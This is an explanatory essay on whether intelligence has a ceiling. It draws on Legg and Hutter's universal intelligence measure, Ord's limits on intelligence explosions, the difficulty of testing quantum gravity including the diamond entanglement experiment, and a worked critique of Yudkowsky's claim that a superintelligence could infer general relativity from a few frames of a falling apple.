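# Does intelligence have a ceiling? The unification of physics, diminishing returns and the practical gains from greater ability

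## What would it mean for intelligence to have a ceiling?

Asking whether intelligence has a ceiling means asking how much more a mind could achieve if it reasoned far better than people do. The question matters most in debates about artificial intelligence, because several companies hope to build a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability, including that of expert teams, in nearly all fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Some people expect such a system to transform science and technology, while others expect it to run into problems quite soon that extra intelligence does not solve.

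Suppose a physicist wants a theory of quantum gravity, which would make quantum mechanics (the theory of atoms and particles) consistent with general relativity (Einstein's account of gravity). She has three candidates, and all three give the same predictions for every experiment that anyone can afford to run. Even if she were a thousand times more intelligent, she would have no basis for choosing among them unless she found a contradiction in one or thought of a cheaper experiment that could distinguish them.

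An engineer laying out the circuits of a chip knows the relevant physics and can use a simulator to score any layout. But there are far more possible layouts than she could ever try, and the best one she finds may use twice as much power as the best possible layout. A better reasoner may well find a better way to search. Genewein and colleagues list optimizations of production chip circuits among the things that current AI systems have already come up with.

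In 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith described on his blog, Noahpinion, the puzzle that had revived the dispute. AI models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, yet employment, productivity and daily life looked much as before. One explanation he reports is friction, such as slow governance. The other is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, so each increase brings a smaller gain than the last.

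### Capability and efficiency

People in this dispute use "intelligence" in two senses. The first is capability, meaning how many tasks a system can do and how well. Legg and Hutter (2007) used the first sense in *Universal Intelligence*, after collecting dozens of older definitions. They define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they deliberately leave out how much computation it needs. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

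In the second sense, intelligence means how efficiently a system uses data and computation. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the standard statement of this view. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. Chollet insists on these conditions because a system can become skilled through sheer quantity of data. Given unlimited recordings of a video game, a program that looks up the most similar past situation and copies the response can reach any level of play without learning anything that carries over to another game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, observes that Chollet's standard is hard to meet by adding training data, but that a test based on it may measure only aptitude for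 one class of puzzle.

The two senses overlap more than they seem to. An agent that does well by Legg and Hutter's standard has to learn each environment from its own experience there, so it needs to use data efficiently. But the standard doesn't account for how much computation the agent uses.

The difference matters because a maximum in one sense need not be a maximum in the other. A student who learns as much from every book as any reader could cannot become more efficient, but with more books and more years she will still be able to do more. In March 2026, in posts that Smith quotes, Chollet wrote that intelligence has an optimality bound, a best possible use of given information that no reasoner can exceed. He was talking about efficiency, while many of the people who disagreed with him were thinking about capability.

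### A score with a maximum

Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into mathematics, and the result is the clearest example of a ceiling anyone has written down. An agent acts, its environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's score is its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

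Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

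The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its world and gives the simpler ones more credence. It revises those credences after each observation, calculates the reward each course of action would bring under each hypothesis, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Even AIXI does not win everywhere, because the best reasoner can only make the best bet on the information it has, and that bet can lose. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each, "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player has noticed the pattern and says "yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might have said "no" and survived.

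On this definition, intelligence has a ceiling by construction. The weights add up to no more than 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so no agent can score above 1. No program can compute K, so nobody can compute the score or run AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only asymptotically, which means a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would score and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do comparably well. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for each equal increase in score. That is a strong form of diminishing returns, though cleverer methods may avoid it.

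The choice of weights is also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but supports tying intelligence to performance in decisions. Chollet objects to any single absolute scale and would measure systems only on tasks that matter to humans. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that intelligence is linear, since an AI system can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another. These objections count against using the score to measure intelligence. They don't undermine the more modest claim that "the best possible reasoner" is a coherent idea, and that such a reasoner would still be ignorant of many things.

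### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that intelligence has a ceiling may mean any of four things:

- Reasoning itself has a maximum, and no mind can be more able than that.
- Returns shrink, but they never end.
- Some other input is the bottleneck: data, experiments or time limit the result, however good the reasoning.
- Better minds would go on solving problems, but the problems that remain are not worth much.

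The numbers in this table are invented. Each entry shows how many problems a reasoner solves in a year, and each problem is worth 1 unless the entry gives a different total.

| What is true | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Ability 5 | Highest possible ability shown, twice the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning has a maximum | 12 | 24 | 36 | no such mind | no such mind | 36 |
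| Returns shrink without ending | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 27 |
| Experiments are the bottleneck | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Remaining problems are worth little | 12 | 24 (worth 15) | 36 (worth 16) | 48 (worth 16) | 60 (worth 16) | 60 (worth 16) |

With shrinking returns, each new level of ability adds 12 divided by the number of that level. The total grows without limit, but slowly, and reaching 60 problems a year takes ability 83. Where experiments are the bottleneck, output stops rising at 20. This looks much more like a ceiling, but adding a second laboratory immediately doubles the output. An observer who saw only that results had levelled off would have to change an input other than ability to tell these situations apart.

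Real cases can combine them. An optimality bound holds for given information, so a reasoner who has reached it can still do better when new data come in. The physicist with three equally good theories may have already extracted all the information in her evidence, in which case further progress depends on new experiments.

The sceptics whom Smith brings together make different claims, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong. Chollet's claim is about a maximum. Clifford Sosin's is about a bottleneck. He argues that people have few, scattered facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them, so a smarter reasoner fills the gaps faster but produces no new facts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from irreducible error, the error that remains in a prediction after perfect use of the available information. They think trained humans are already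 close to that limit in forecasting elections. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested asking instead about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people would achieve if intelligence rose a little and everything else stayed fixed.

Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the unit of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so 400 more points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Measured in odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Similarly, a system that goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability gains less than one percentage point but completes ten times as many tasks between failures. Whether that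 is a small gain depends on the consequences of a failure.

### Where progress could stop

Ord's paper is about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, a loop that some expect to produce an "intelligence explosion". He thinks the improvement will level off somewhere and lists six kinds of ceiling where that might happen.

The limits of intelligence itself set the highest ceiling. An optimal reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn things, would still lose some games that start from an unfair position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Limits on resources set a lower ceiling. Even perfect algorithms on perfect hardware need matter and energy, and the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, so if a mind that drew on a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one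 that drew on a single star, it would take a very long time to create.

Two more of Ord's ceilings are limits of particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may do far less computation per unit of energy or matter than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computation far less effectively than is possible. Training data could also be a limit, because the records people have left contain little of what they cannot put into words. A very intelligent system might lack certain skills because it had nothing to learn them from. Finally, progress may stall before it reaches any of these ceilings because of a flaw in the AI system that started it.

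Only the limits of intelligence itself set a maximum for reasoning. New kinds of chips or algorithms would raise the technological limits, and the missing kind of data would raise another. If AI models stopped improving next year, the most likely explanations would be low on Ord's list and would give almost no evidence about how good a reasoner can be. Ord also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue all the way to perfect rationality, when it might stop well short.

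### How high, and in which tasks

A ceiling can exist and still lie far above human beings. Chollet, who is sceptical of unbounded intelligence, wrote in 2019 that there is no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and he gave examples of how specialized human thinking is. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map almost at a glance, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They pack shapes well in two dimensions and less well in three, and they can do almost nothing in four.

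Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, because machines can run faster, hold more in memory and copy themselves along with everything they have learned. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity and that bottlenecks are real, but argues that humans have plenty of limitations too and still far surpassed chimpanzees. That comparison shows that a large gap between minds is possible, but not that there is room for an equally large one above humans. Smith thinks there may not be, at least for everyday judgement such as choosing where to have lunch.

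The answer surely varies with the task. An attentive child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the headroom (the distance between present performance and the best that physics or mathematics allows) is zero. Nobody, not even AIXI, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. The engineer's chip may have a lot of headroom, and she can demonstrate some of it by finding a better layout. The headroom in quantum gravity is much harder to judge, because decades without an answer could mean that the evidence is missing or that nobody has yet been clever enough.

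## What does the failure to unify quantum mechanics and relativity show?

Quantum gravity is a common example for people who doubt that greater intelligence would achieve much more, because very able physicists have worked on it for decades without success. *A Spin-Based Pathway to Testing the Quantum Nature of Gravity* (Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2025) refers to a century of theoretical work. Whether that failure is evidence about minds more intelligent than ours depends on its cause.

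### Why the two theories conflict

Quantum mechanics describes matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. A particle can lack a definite position and instead be in a superposition, a state that combines several positions, and the theory gives the probability of finding the particle at each one. General relativity describes gravity as the shape of space and time. Mass and energy curve space and time, and this curvature determines how planets and light move. In this theory, the shape is definite at every place and moment.

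The two theories conflict when both apply to the same object. Suppose a small weight is in a superposition of two places. Its mass should bend spacetime around both positions, but general relativity allows only one shape. The theories also treat time differently. Ordinary quantum mechanics assumes a clock outside the system, whereas in general relativity time is part of the spacetime that the theory has to explain. If physicists apply the quantum rules to spacetime as a whole, one of the resulting equations implies that nothing ever changes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, lists this "problem of time" among the obstacles to quantizing general relativity directly, a programme whose original version stalled in the 1980s. Another obstacle is that the order in which two quantities are multiplied matters in quantum theory but not in classical theory,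 so a single classical theory can lead to several quantum ones.

Physicists had already developed quantum theories of the other forces, but the method they used fails for gravity at very high energies. To calculate how two electrons repel each other, physicists add up all the ways the electrons could exchange particles of light, including exchanges of arbitrarily high energy. The sum is infinite. In electromagnetism, the infinities affect only a few quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge. Physicists use the measured values of those quantities, a step called renormalization, and all the other results are finite. But gravity acts on energy, so it gets stronger as the energy of a process rises. Each more accurate round of calculation then produces new kinds of infinities, and removing each kind requires another measured number. The theory would need infinitely many of these numbers,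 so it can't predict anything at very high energies.

The method works at low energies because each successive correction is smaller than the last by a factor of roughly (E/E_P)², where E is the energy of the process and E_P is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10^19 GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a hydrogen atom.) According to *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement* (Aziz and Howl, 2025), it is widely accepted that any full theory of quantum gravity should agree with this approximation at low energies. Near the Planck energy, all the corrections become equally large, so physicists need a new theory.

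Physicists have several candidate theories for reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and one of the vibrations behaves like a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Loop quantum gravity applies the quantum rules to the geometry of space, so areas and volumes are made up of smallest possible units. Jonathan Oppenheim's postquantum theory keeps spacetime classical and makes its interaction with quantum matter partly random.

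### The missing data

The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10^4 GeV. The Planck energy is nearly 10^15 times higher. It is only about as much as the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol, but an experiment would have to put all of it into one collision between two particles. With the same magnets, an accelerator's energy rises in proportion to the size of its ring. The collider's ring is 27 kilometres round, so a ring that could reach the Planck energy would be about 2,400 light-years round.

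Existing collisions don't contain useful hints either. At the collider's energy, (E/E_P)² is about 10^-30, so the quantum corrections are a minute fraction of gravity, which is already far too weak to detect between two protons. In *The End of (one type of) Physics, and the Rise of the Machines*, the mathematician Peter Woit (2018) pointed out that the standard model, the present theory of particles, fits essentially all the collider data. The borderline exceptions amounted to a handful of numbers, which many people had already studied.

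In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei includes a lack of data among the things that limit what intelligence can do, and describes particle physicists as ingenious people with many theories and too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do "drastically better", except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In the long run, he expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits, but not around the laws of physics. A bigger accelerator could decide between theories whose predictions differ at energies a little above those reached today. It would not help much at the Planck energy, because even a design a thousand times more compact would need a ring more than two light-years in circumference.

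In November 2026 the science writer Hontas Farmer, in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objected to headlines that treat quantum gravity as a mathematics problem. A valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a consistent physical theory may describe a universe other than ours, and only observation can rule that out. Farmer expects that an AI system could propose a new theory, perhaps a better one than people have now, but it would then have to be tested against data that nobody has yet collected. The argument applies equally to theories proposed by humans.

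Farmer's example is general relativity. Einstein used it to calculate an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, and got the right number without adjusting anything. Physicists still wanted a prediction of something new, and during a solar eclipse in 1919 astronomers tested whether starlight bends near the Sun by twice the Newtonian estimate. The example supports Farmer's point about testing, but it also shows how much the thinking contributed. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for decades before anyone had a theory that explained it, and they could look for the bending of starlight with telescopes and an eclipse once a theory predicted how much to expect.

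### Four ways to read the failure

Humans' failure to find a theory of quantum gravity is weak evidence that no mind could ever find one. Establishing such a ceiling, even for this one problem, would require an argument that covers every possible reasoner, like the proof that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of an environment. Nobody has such an argument for quantum gravity. One reader of Woit's blog suggested that the theory might be beyond human conception even if a machine found it. Woit replied that a mind clever enough to find it should be clever enough to write a textbook. Even if he is wrong, the limit would be on human understanding, because the machine would still have found the theory.

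A more common claim is that good candidate theories exist, but physicists lack the data to choose between them. New evidence could relieve this bottleneck. Amodei and Farmer both give good reasons to think that it explains much of the failure to unify quantum mechanics and relativity. *Table-top nanodiamond interferometer enabling quantum gravity tests* (2024) goes further and argues that physicists lack the evidence even to establish whether gravity needs to be quantum.

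However, the claim is strongest if the candidate theories are finished, like the three that the physicist imagined earlier had to choose from. The real candidates are unfinished. Woit says that string theory's problem is worse than hard calculations, because it has no known equations to solve. Oppenheim writes that the main open problem in loop quantum gravity has long been to show that the theory reproduces general relativity for large objects. A better reasoner could start by finishing these theories.

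Someone may also find the theory and it may have little practical use. The problem would then be an example of low practical value, and would give no reason to think that reasoning has a maximum. A chemical bond involves a few billionths of a GeV, where (E/E_P)² is around 10^-55, so chemists and drug designers don't need a theory of quantum gravity. The theory would matter for black holes and the first moments of the universe. Practical benefits might come indirectly, from instruments developed during the research or from an unforeseen consequence of the theory. Even if they never came, better batteries and vaccines would be just as useful.

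Finally, the problem may be hard only for humans. Chimpanzees could fail at long division for a century without giving any evidence about what people can do. If quantum gravity is like that, human failure doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail, though it doesn't show that one would succeed either. Mercury's orbit is a small historical example of evidence that was available before anyone had the idea that explained it. The claim that a superintelligence could think of general relativity after watching a few frames of video of a falling apple is an extreme version of the same thought.

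All four readings fit the fact that a great deal of work has so far produced no tested theory. Only new data, or a much better reasoner working from the same data, would help tell them apart.

### What better reasoning could do

Even without new data, a reasoner can exclude theories that contradict themselves or fail to reproduce what physicists already know. Oppenheim proposes three checks for any candidate:

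- It should give the right entropy for a black hole. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a thing could have, and a quantum theory should get the accepted figure by counting them.
- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, so that the physics does not depend on how one labels the points of spacetime.
- It should turn into general relativity when quantum effects are negligible.

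Oppenheim used these checks to reject, without an experiment, the claims of a November 2026 preprint that credited help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. But the checks have limits. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the accepted figure also comes from theory. And if two theories pass every check, Farmer's objection applies to both. Consistency shortens the list of candidates, but nobody knows whether it would leave one, several or none.

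Old measurements could help as well. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Woit quotes, has wondered whether an AI system could work out the consequences of string theory even if the mathematics were too hard for any human. Physicists could then test the theory by comparing those results with the physical constants they have already measured. Woit replies that there is not yet any theory for the machine to calculate with. If he is right, somebody must first work out what the theory is, which is again a task for reasoning.

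The other reply to the data problem is that better minds could think of cheaper experiments. Physicists have already devised one that would test whether gravity is quantum without needing anything near the Planck energy.

### A test on a laboratory bench

At a conference in 1957, Richard Feynman imagined putting an object in a superposition of two places and letting its gravity act on a second object. For decades physicists thought this was unfeasible, and it was unclear exactly what to measure. Two groups then proposed a concrete version, one of them in *A Spin Entanglement Witness for Quantum Gravity* (Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2017). The experiment would test whether gravity can entangle two objects, that is, put them in a joint state that can't be described as a separate state for each.

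The objects would be two diamonds, each about a micrometre across and weighing around 10^-14 kg. Each diamond contains a defect with a spin, which acts like a tiny magnet. The experimenter puts each spin into a superposition of up and down, and an uneven magnetic field pushes the two parts of the superposition in opposite directions, so that each diamond is in two places. Both diamonds fall freely side by side for up to a second. The experimenter brings the two parts of each superposition back together, measures the spins, and repeats the procedure many times.

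While the diamonds fall, gravity shifts the phase of their shared quantum wave, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle. The shift is

φ = G m² t / (ħ d)

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of each diamond, t is the time, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and d is the distance between the diamonds. Suppose their centres are 40 micrometres apart and each diamond is split by 10 micrometres. There are four combinations of positions, with distances of 30, 40, 40 and 50 micrometres. After one second the shifts are about 2.11, 1.58, 1.58 and 1.26 radians. If each diamond had simply picked up a shift of its own, the nearest and farthest combinations would add up to the same total as the two middle ones. They come to 0.21 radians more, and that remainder belongs to the pair. It is what entangles the diamonds.

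This would be evidence about gravity because of a theorem in quantum information theory. Two people in separate rooms, each with a quantum object, cannot entangle the objects if they can only work on them locally and talk by telephone. The argument is that if gravity is classical and acts locally, it can carry only the sort of information a telephone can. So if gravity entangles the diamonds, it isn't classical.

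Nobody has done the experiment yet. *White paper* (October 2026), by Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues, with more than a hundred signatories, describes one of the main difficulties, which is that random jolts to the apparatus blur the phase. With diamonds of this size, the noise has to stay near 2 × 10^-16 metres per second squared per square root of a hertz. Good vibration isolation on a laboratory bench reaches about 10^-8, which is about fifty million times too high. The paper suggests that methods under development for future gravitational-wave detectors could help.

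Experiments are similarly far from the required mass. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino and Hornberger, 2025) reports superpositions of sodium particles of more than 170,000 daltons, or about 3 × 10^-22 kg. The diamonds would be some 35 million times heavier. New physics may also appear before experiments reach that mass. Roger Penrose has argued that gravity makes large superpositions unstable, and by his formula one of 5.7 × 10^-16 kg would collapse within a second. The experimenters also have to suppress the electrical forces between the diamonds, because these forces could entangle the diamonds too.

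Researchers are making progress on related measurements. In August 2026, an international team reported that it had split the wave of a rubidium atom, held one part still and let the other fall. The phase difference between the two parts matched the prediction from Einstein's equivalence principle. JNS's *Israeli scientists’ falling-atom experiment points to new tests at the quantum-gravity frontier* notes that this does not show that gravity is quantum. A measurement of the gravitational pull between the smallest objects so far followed in November. *Scientists Measure Gravitational Pull Between The Smallest Objects Yet* (Starr, 2026) describes it as part of the same quest. Physics World reports that Bose expects a related test of quantum gravity to take at least 15 years of work.

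Physicists also disagree about what a positive result would mean. Aziz and Howl argue that classical gravity could entangle the diamonds, because in quantum field theory matter can carry quantum information between them. In *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized matter fields* (2025), Diósi replies that an exact calculation rules this out. *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement* (2025) adds that any entanglement in Aziz and Howl's model would come from the matter, not from gravity. Howl and Diósi both signed the 2026 white paper, so both still want the experiment done.

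Theoretical work has already made the experiment easier. The original proposal needed gaps of a few hundred micrometres and several seconds of fall. Physicists have since calculated that a shield between the diamonds would allow gaps of 30 to 50 micrometres, with much smaller superpositions. In *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime*, Oppenheim (2026) derives that a broad class of theories with classical gravity could imitate the entanglement only by smearing out the masses over a distance similar to the gap between them, which would weaken the force between them about tenfold. An experimenter could therefore exclude this explanation by measuring the force to within tens of per cent, which is far easier than creating the entanglement.

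So greater ingenuity could partly solve the data problem, but the cheaper experiment also answers a narrower question. Bose and colleagues explain that a broad set of quantum gravity theories make the same prediction at these low energies. Detecting entanglement would count against theories like Oppenheim's, in which spacetime stays classical, but it would not help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity. Nobody has found a comparably cheap experiment that would, and it is uncertain whether one exists.

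### Can one problem stand for all problems?

Quantum gravity is a famous example because it is unsolved, which makes it a poor sample for judging what reasoners can do. A teacher who looked only at the exam questions that nobody had answered would learn little about how the class did, and less about how a better class would do. Any group of reasoners, however able, will have unsolved problems, and those with the least evidence will tend to remain unsolved longest.

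Quantum gravity is also an extreme case, because few other questions in science have their decisive evidence 10^15 times beyond the reach of the best instrument. A mathematician needs no instrument, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The engineer with the chip has a simulator. The availability of evidence varies even within fundamental physics. In a comment on Woit's post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that machine learning would be of little use for quantum gravity without the right experiments, but could help a great deal in the debate over whether dark matter exists or gravity needs modifying, because data are available. Amodei thinks that the returns to intelligence differ from field to field, and he expects them to be high for new tools and methods in biology.

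The sceptics can fairly draw a more limited conclusion, that on some problems, as in quantum gravity, the theories are unfinished and the evidence is so expensive that even an excellent reasoner may spend years waiting for an experiment. Studying quantum gravity can't show how much of science and engineering is like this. Solving it wouldn't show that either, since a tested theory of quantum gravity would leave other problems, such as predicting a coin toss, as hard as before.

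## How much could a better reasoner infer from the same evidence?

A better reasoner might infer more from the evidence people already have, without any new experiments. How much more depends on how far people fall short of the optimality bound. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they fall very far short, and his example of the falling apple is the boldest version of that view.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, a human race with an average IQ of 140 sees stars flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The first 4.2 million bits form a picture, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. People work out from the first picture that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second shows that the objects move, the third gives their acceleration, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected. Yudkowsky then turns to our world and writes that a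 superintelligence watching through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. It might need only one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be directly considering general relativity "as a hypothesis". He allows that it might still favour Newton's mechanics, and it could think of general relativity without having any good reason to believe it.

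### Counting evidence in bits

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of learning from data that AIXI uses to form its beliefs. A hypothesis that takes K bits to write down gets a starting weight of 2^(−K), as environments do in Legg and Hutter's score. After each observation, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D, the result is

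weight of A / weight of B = 2^(K_B − K_A) · P(D | A) / P(D | B)

An observation that is twice as probable under A as under B doubles the ratio of A's probability to B's, and so counts as one bit of evidence for A. Suppose A takes 1,000 bits more to write down than B. A then starts out less probable than B by a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, and needs more than 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour to become more probable than B.

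A single webcam image can contain millions of bits of data, far more than 1,000, but a bit of data is not necessarily a bit of evidence. If A and B predict the same picture equally well, a billion copies of it leave the ratio unchanged. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, writing that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

In one sense, his claim is trivially true of the ideal learner, whose list of every computable theory includes general relativity before it sees any apple. The claim is more interesting for a finite mind, which has to find general relativity among an enormous number of other theories.

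### What three frames show

At the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections to Newton's gravity are of order

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10^-10

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. The correction to that distance is about 1.5 × 10^-11 metres, which is less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the correction is more than 60 million times too small to see. Even a far better camera might not help, because a viewer who doesn't know the strength of gravity beforehand would simply take the correction as part of it. The apple's motion therefore gives practically no evidence for Einstein over Newton.

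In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through the example, assuming that the superintelligence can decode the image file and do any mathematics. The first frame rules out every world in which that picture could not occur. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, marks near the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edge. Some marks disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other, so the patch is probably a solid object in three dimensions. With the third frame, the superintelligence can consider acceleration. After that, the returns diminish fast, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20. The later pictures in Yudkowsky's story also add less, and his characters eventually learn far more by reading the aliens' physics papers.

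The next step, from a falling apple to Newton's law that all masses attract each other, is much harder. Two falling apples speed up at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the law. If each apple weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. With no other forces, each would move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in converting force to acceleration. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more than the attraction. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

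Several other theories fit the video at least as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. The video also can't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes. The grass doesn't help either, since the viewer doesn't know its mass, its density or what keeps it upright.

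Finally, titotal reveals that both sample pictures in the post are computer graphics. The programs that produced them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

This is a convincing case against the claim titotal set out to refute, that a superintelligence would rate Newtonian gravity as highly probable after three frames and general relativity as fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, but titotal replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames give anyone usable knowledge.

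### Could the apple contain more evidence?

The simplest of several objections from readers of titotal's post is that real videos contain more information than the two sample pictures. They show shadows, reflections and a background, from which a good reasoner could estimate the size of the light source or the texture of the ground. That is surely right, and people would miss much of this information. But it helps a reasoner work out gravity only if something in the scene behaves differently under different theories of gravity, as planetary positions do over a few centuries.

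A second objection is that the light from the apple matters more than its fall. A reasoner might infer the laws of electromagnetism from the apple's colours and shading, then special relativity (Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity), and then general relativity. Physicists took roughly this route. But a webcam reduces light to three numbers per pixel, using filters whose frequencies the viewer doesn't know, and its noise would hide any fine lines in the spectrum. It also can't show how fast light travels, because light covers 10,000 kilometres between frames.

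Other readers doubted that general relativity is the longer theory. Its main equation fits on one line for anyone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might find curved spaces as natural as people find flat ones. titotal answered that a programmer simulating an apple would never bother with general relativity, but that argument is about ease of calculation, and Solomonoff induction counts only the length of the description. Nobody has measured the difference in length, so the figure of 1,000 bits is only an illustration. In the discussion, titotal conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew all the physics that Einstein knew, but someone who has seen only three frames doesn't know that physics.

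The strongest objection relies on unlimited computation. A reasoner could simulate every universe with simple laws and look for those that contain apples, cameras and someone who would film an apple. Such a universe probably needs stable atoms, chemistry and stars, which Newton's mechanics alone does not provide. The evidence would then come from the apple's existence, and its motion would hardly matter. One reader guessed that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes.

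This might work for an ideal reasoner, but the hypothesis has to specify both the laws and how they lead to these particular pixels, which includes describing the planet, the apple and the camera. That second part could be much longer than the laws, so the search might favor a theory with worse physics but a shorter account of the pixels. Yudkowsky also asks us to imagine this search with infinite computing power, and nobody has shown that a physical machine could usefully approximate it. The objection therefore supports his view that the optimality bound is very high, but gives little reason to think that any real superintelligence would get close to it.

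### What Einstein had to work with

Mercury's orbit provides evidence that the apple doesn't. The drift that Einstein explained, 43 arcseconds a century, is only about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, but it accumulates. Suppose astronomers can measure a century's drift to within 1 arcsecond and their errors follow a bell curve. The observation is then 43 standard deviations from Newton's prediction and matches general relativity's. That gives 43² / (2 ln 2), or about 1,330 bits of evidence favoring general relativity, enough to make up for 1,000 bits of extra length.

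Even so, it might not have been enough to overturn Newton. Astronomers could keep his theory by supposing that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. If the mass and orbit of such a planet take 100 bits to describe, Newton's theory with Vulcan beats general relativity until a search fails to find the planet. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as a case study of discovery with scarce data. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy argues that an AI system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would also have invented the extra planet.

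Solomonoff induction also treats old and new evidence alike, whereas physicists usually give more weight to new predictions, as Farmer does, because people can adjust a theory to fit what they already know. In Solomonoff induction, each adjustment makes the theory longer, which already lowers its prior probability.

Einstein started from abstract principles, not from Mercury. As Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, he found a theory that satisfied those principles and only then looked for evidence. One of his starting points was that a physicist in an accelerating lift in space could not tell the acceleration from gravity. The same ambiguity, in titotal's spaceship, prevents a viewer from deducing Newton's gravity from the apple, but Einstein took it as a clue to what gravity is.

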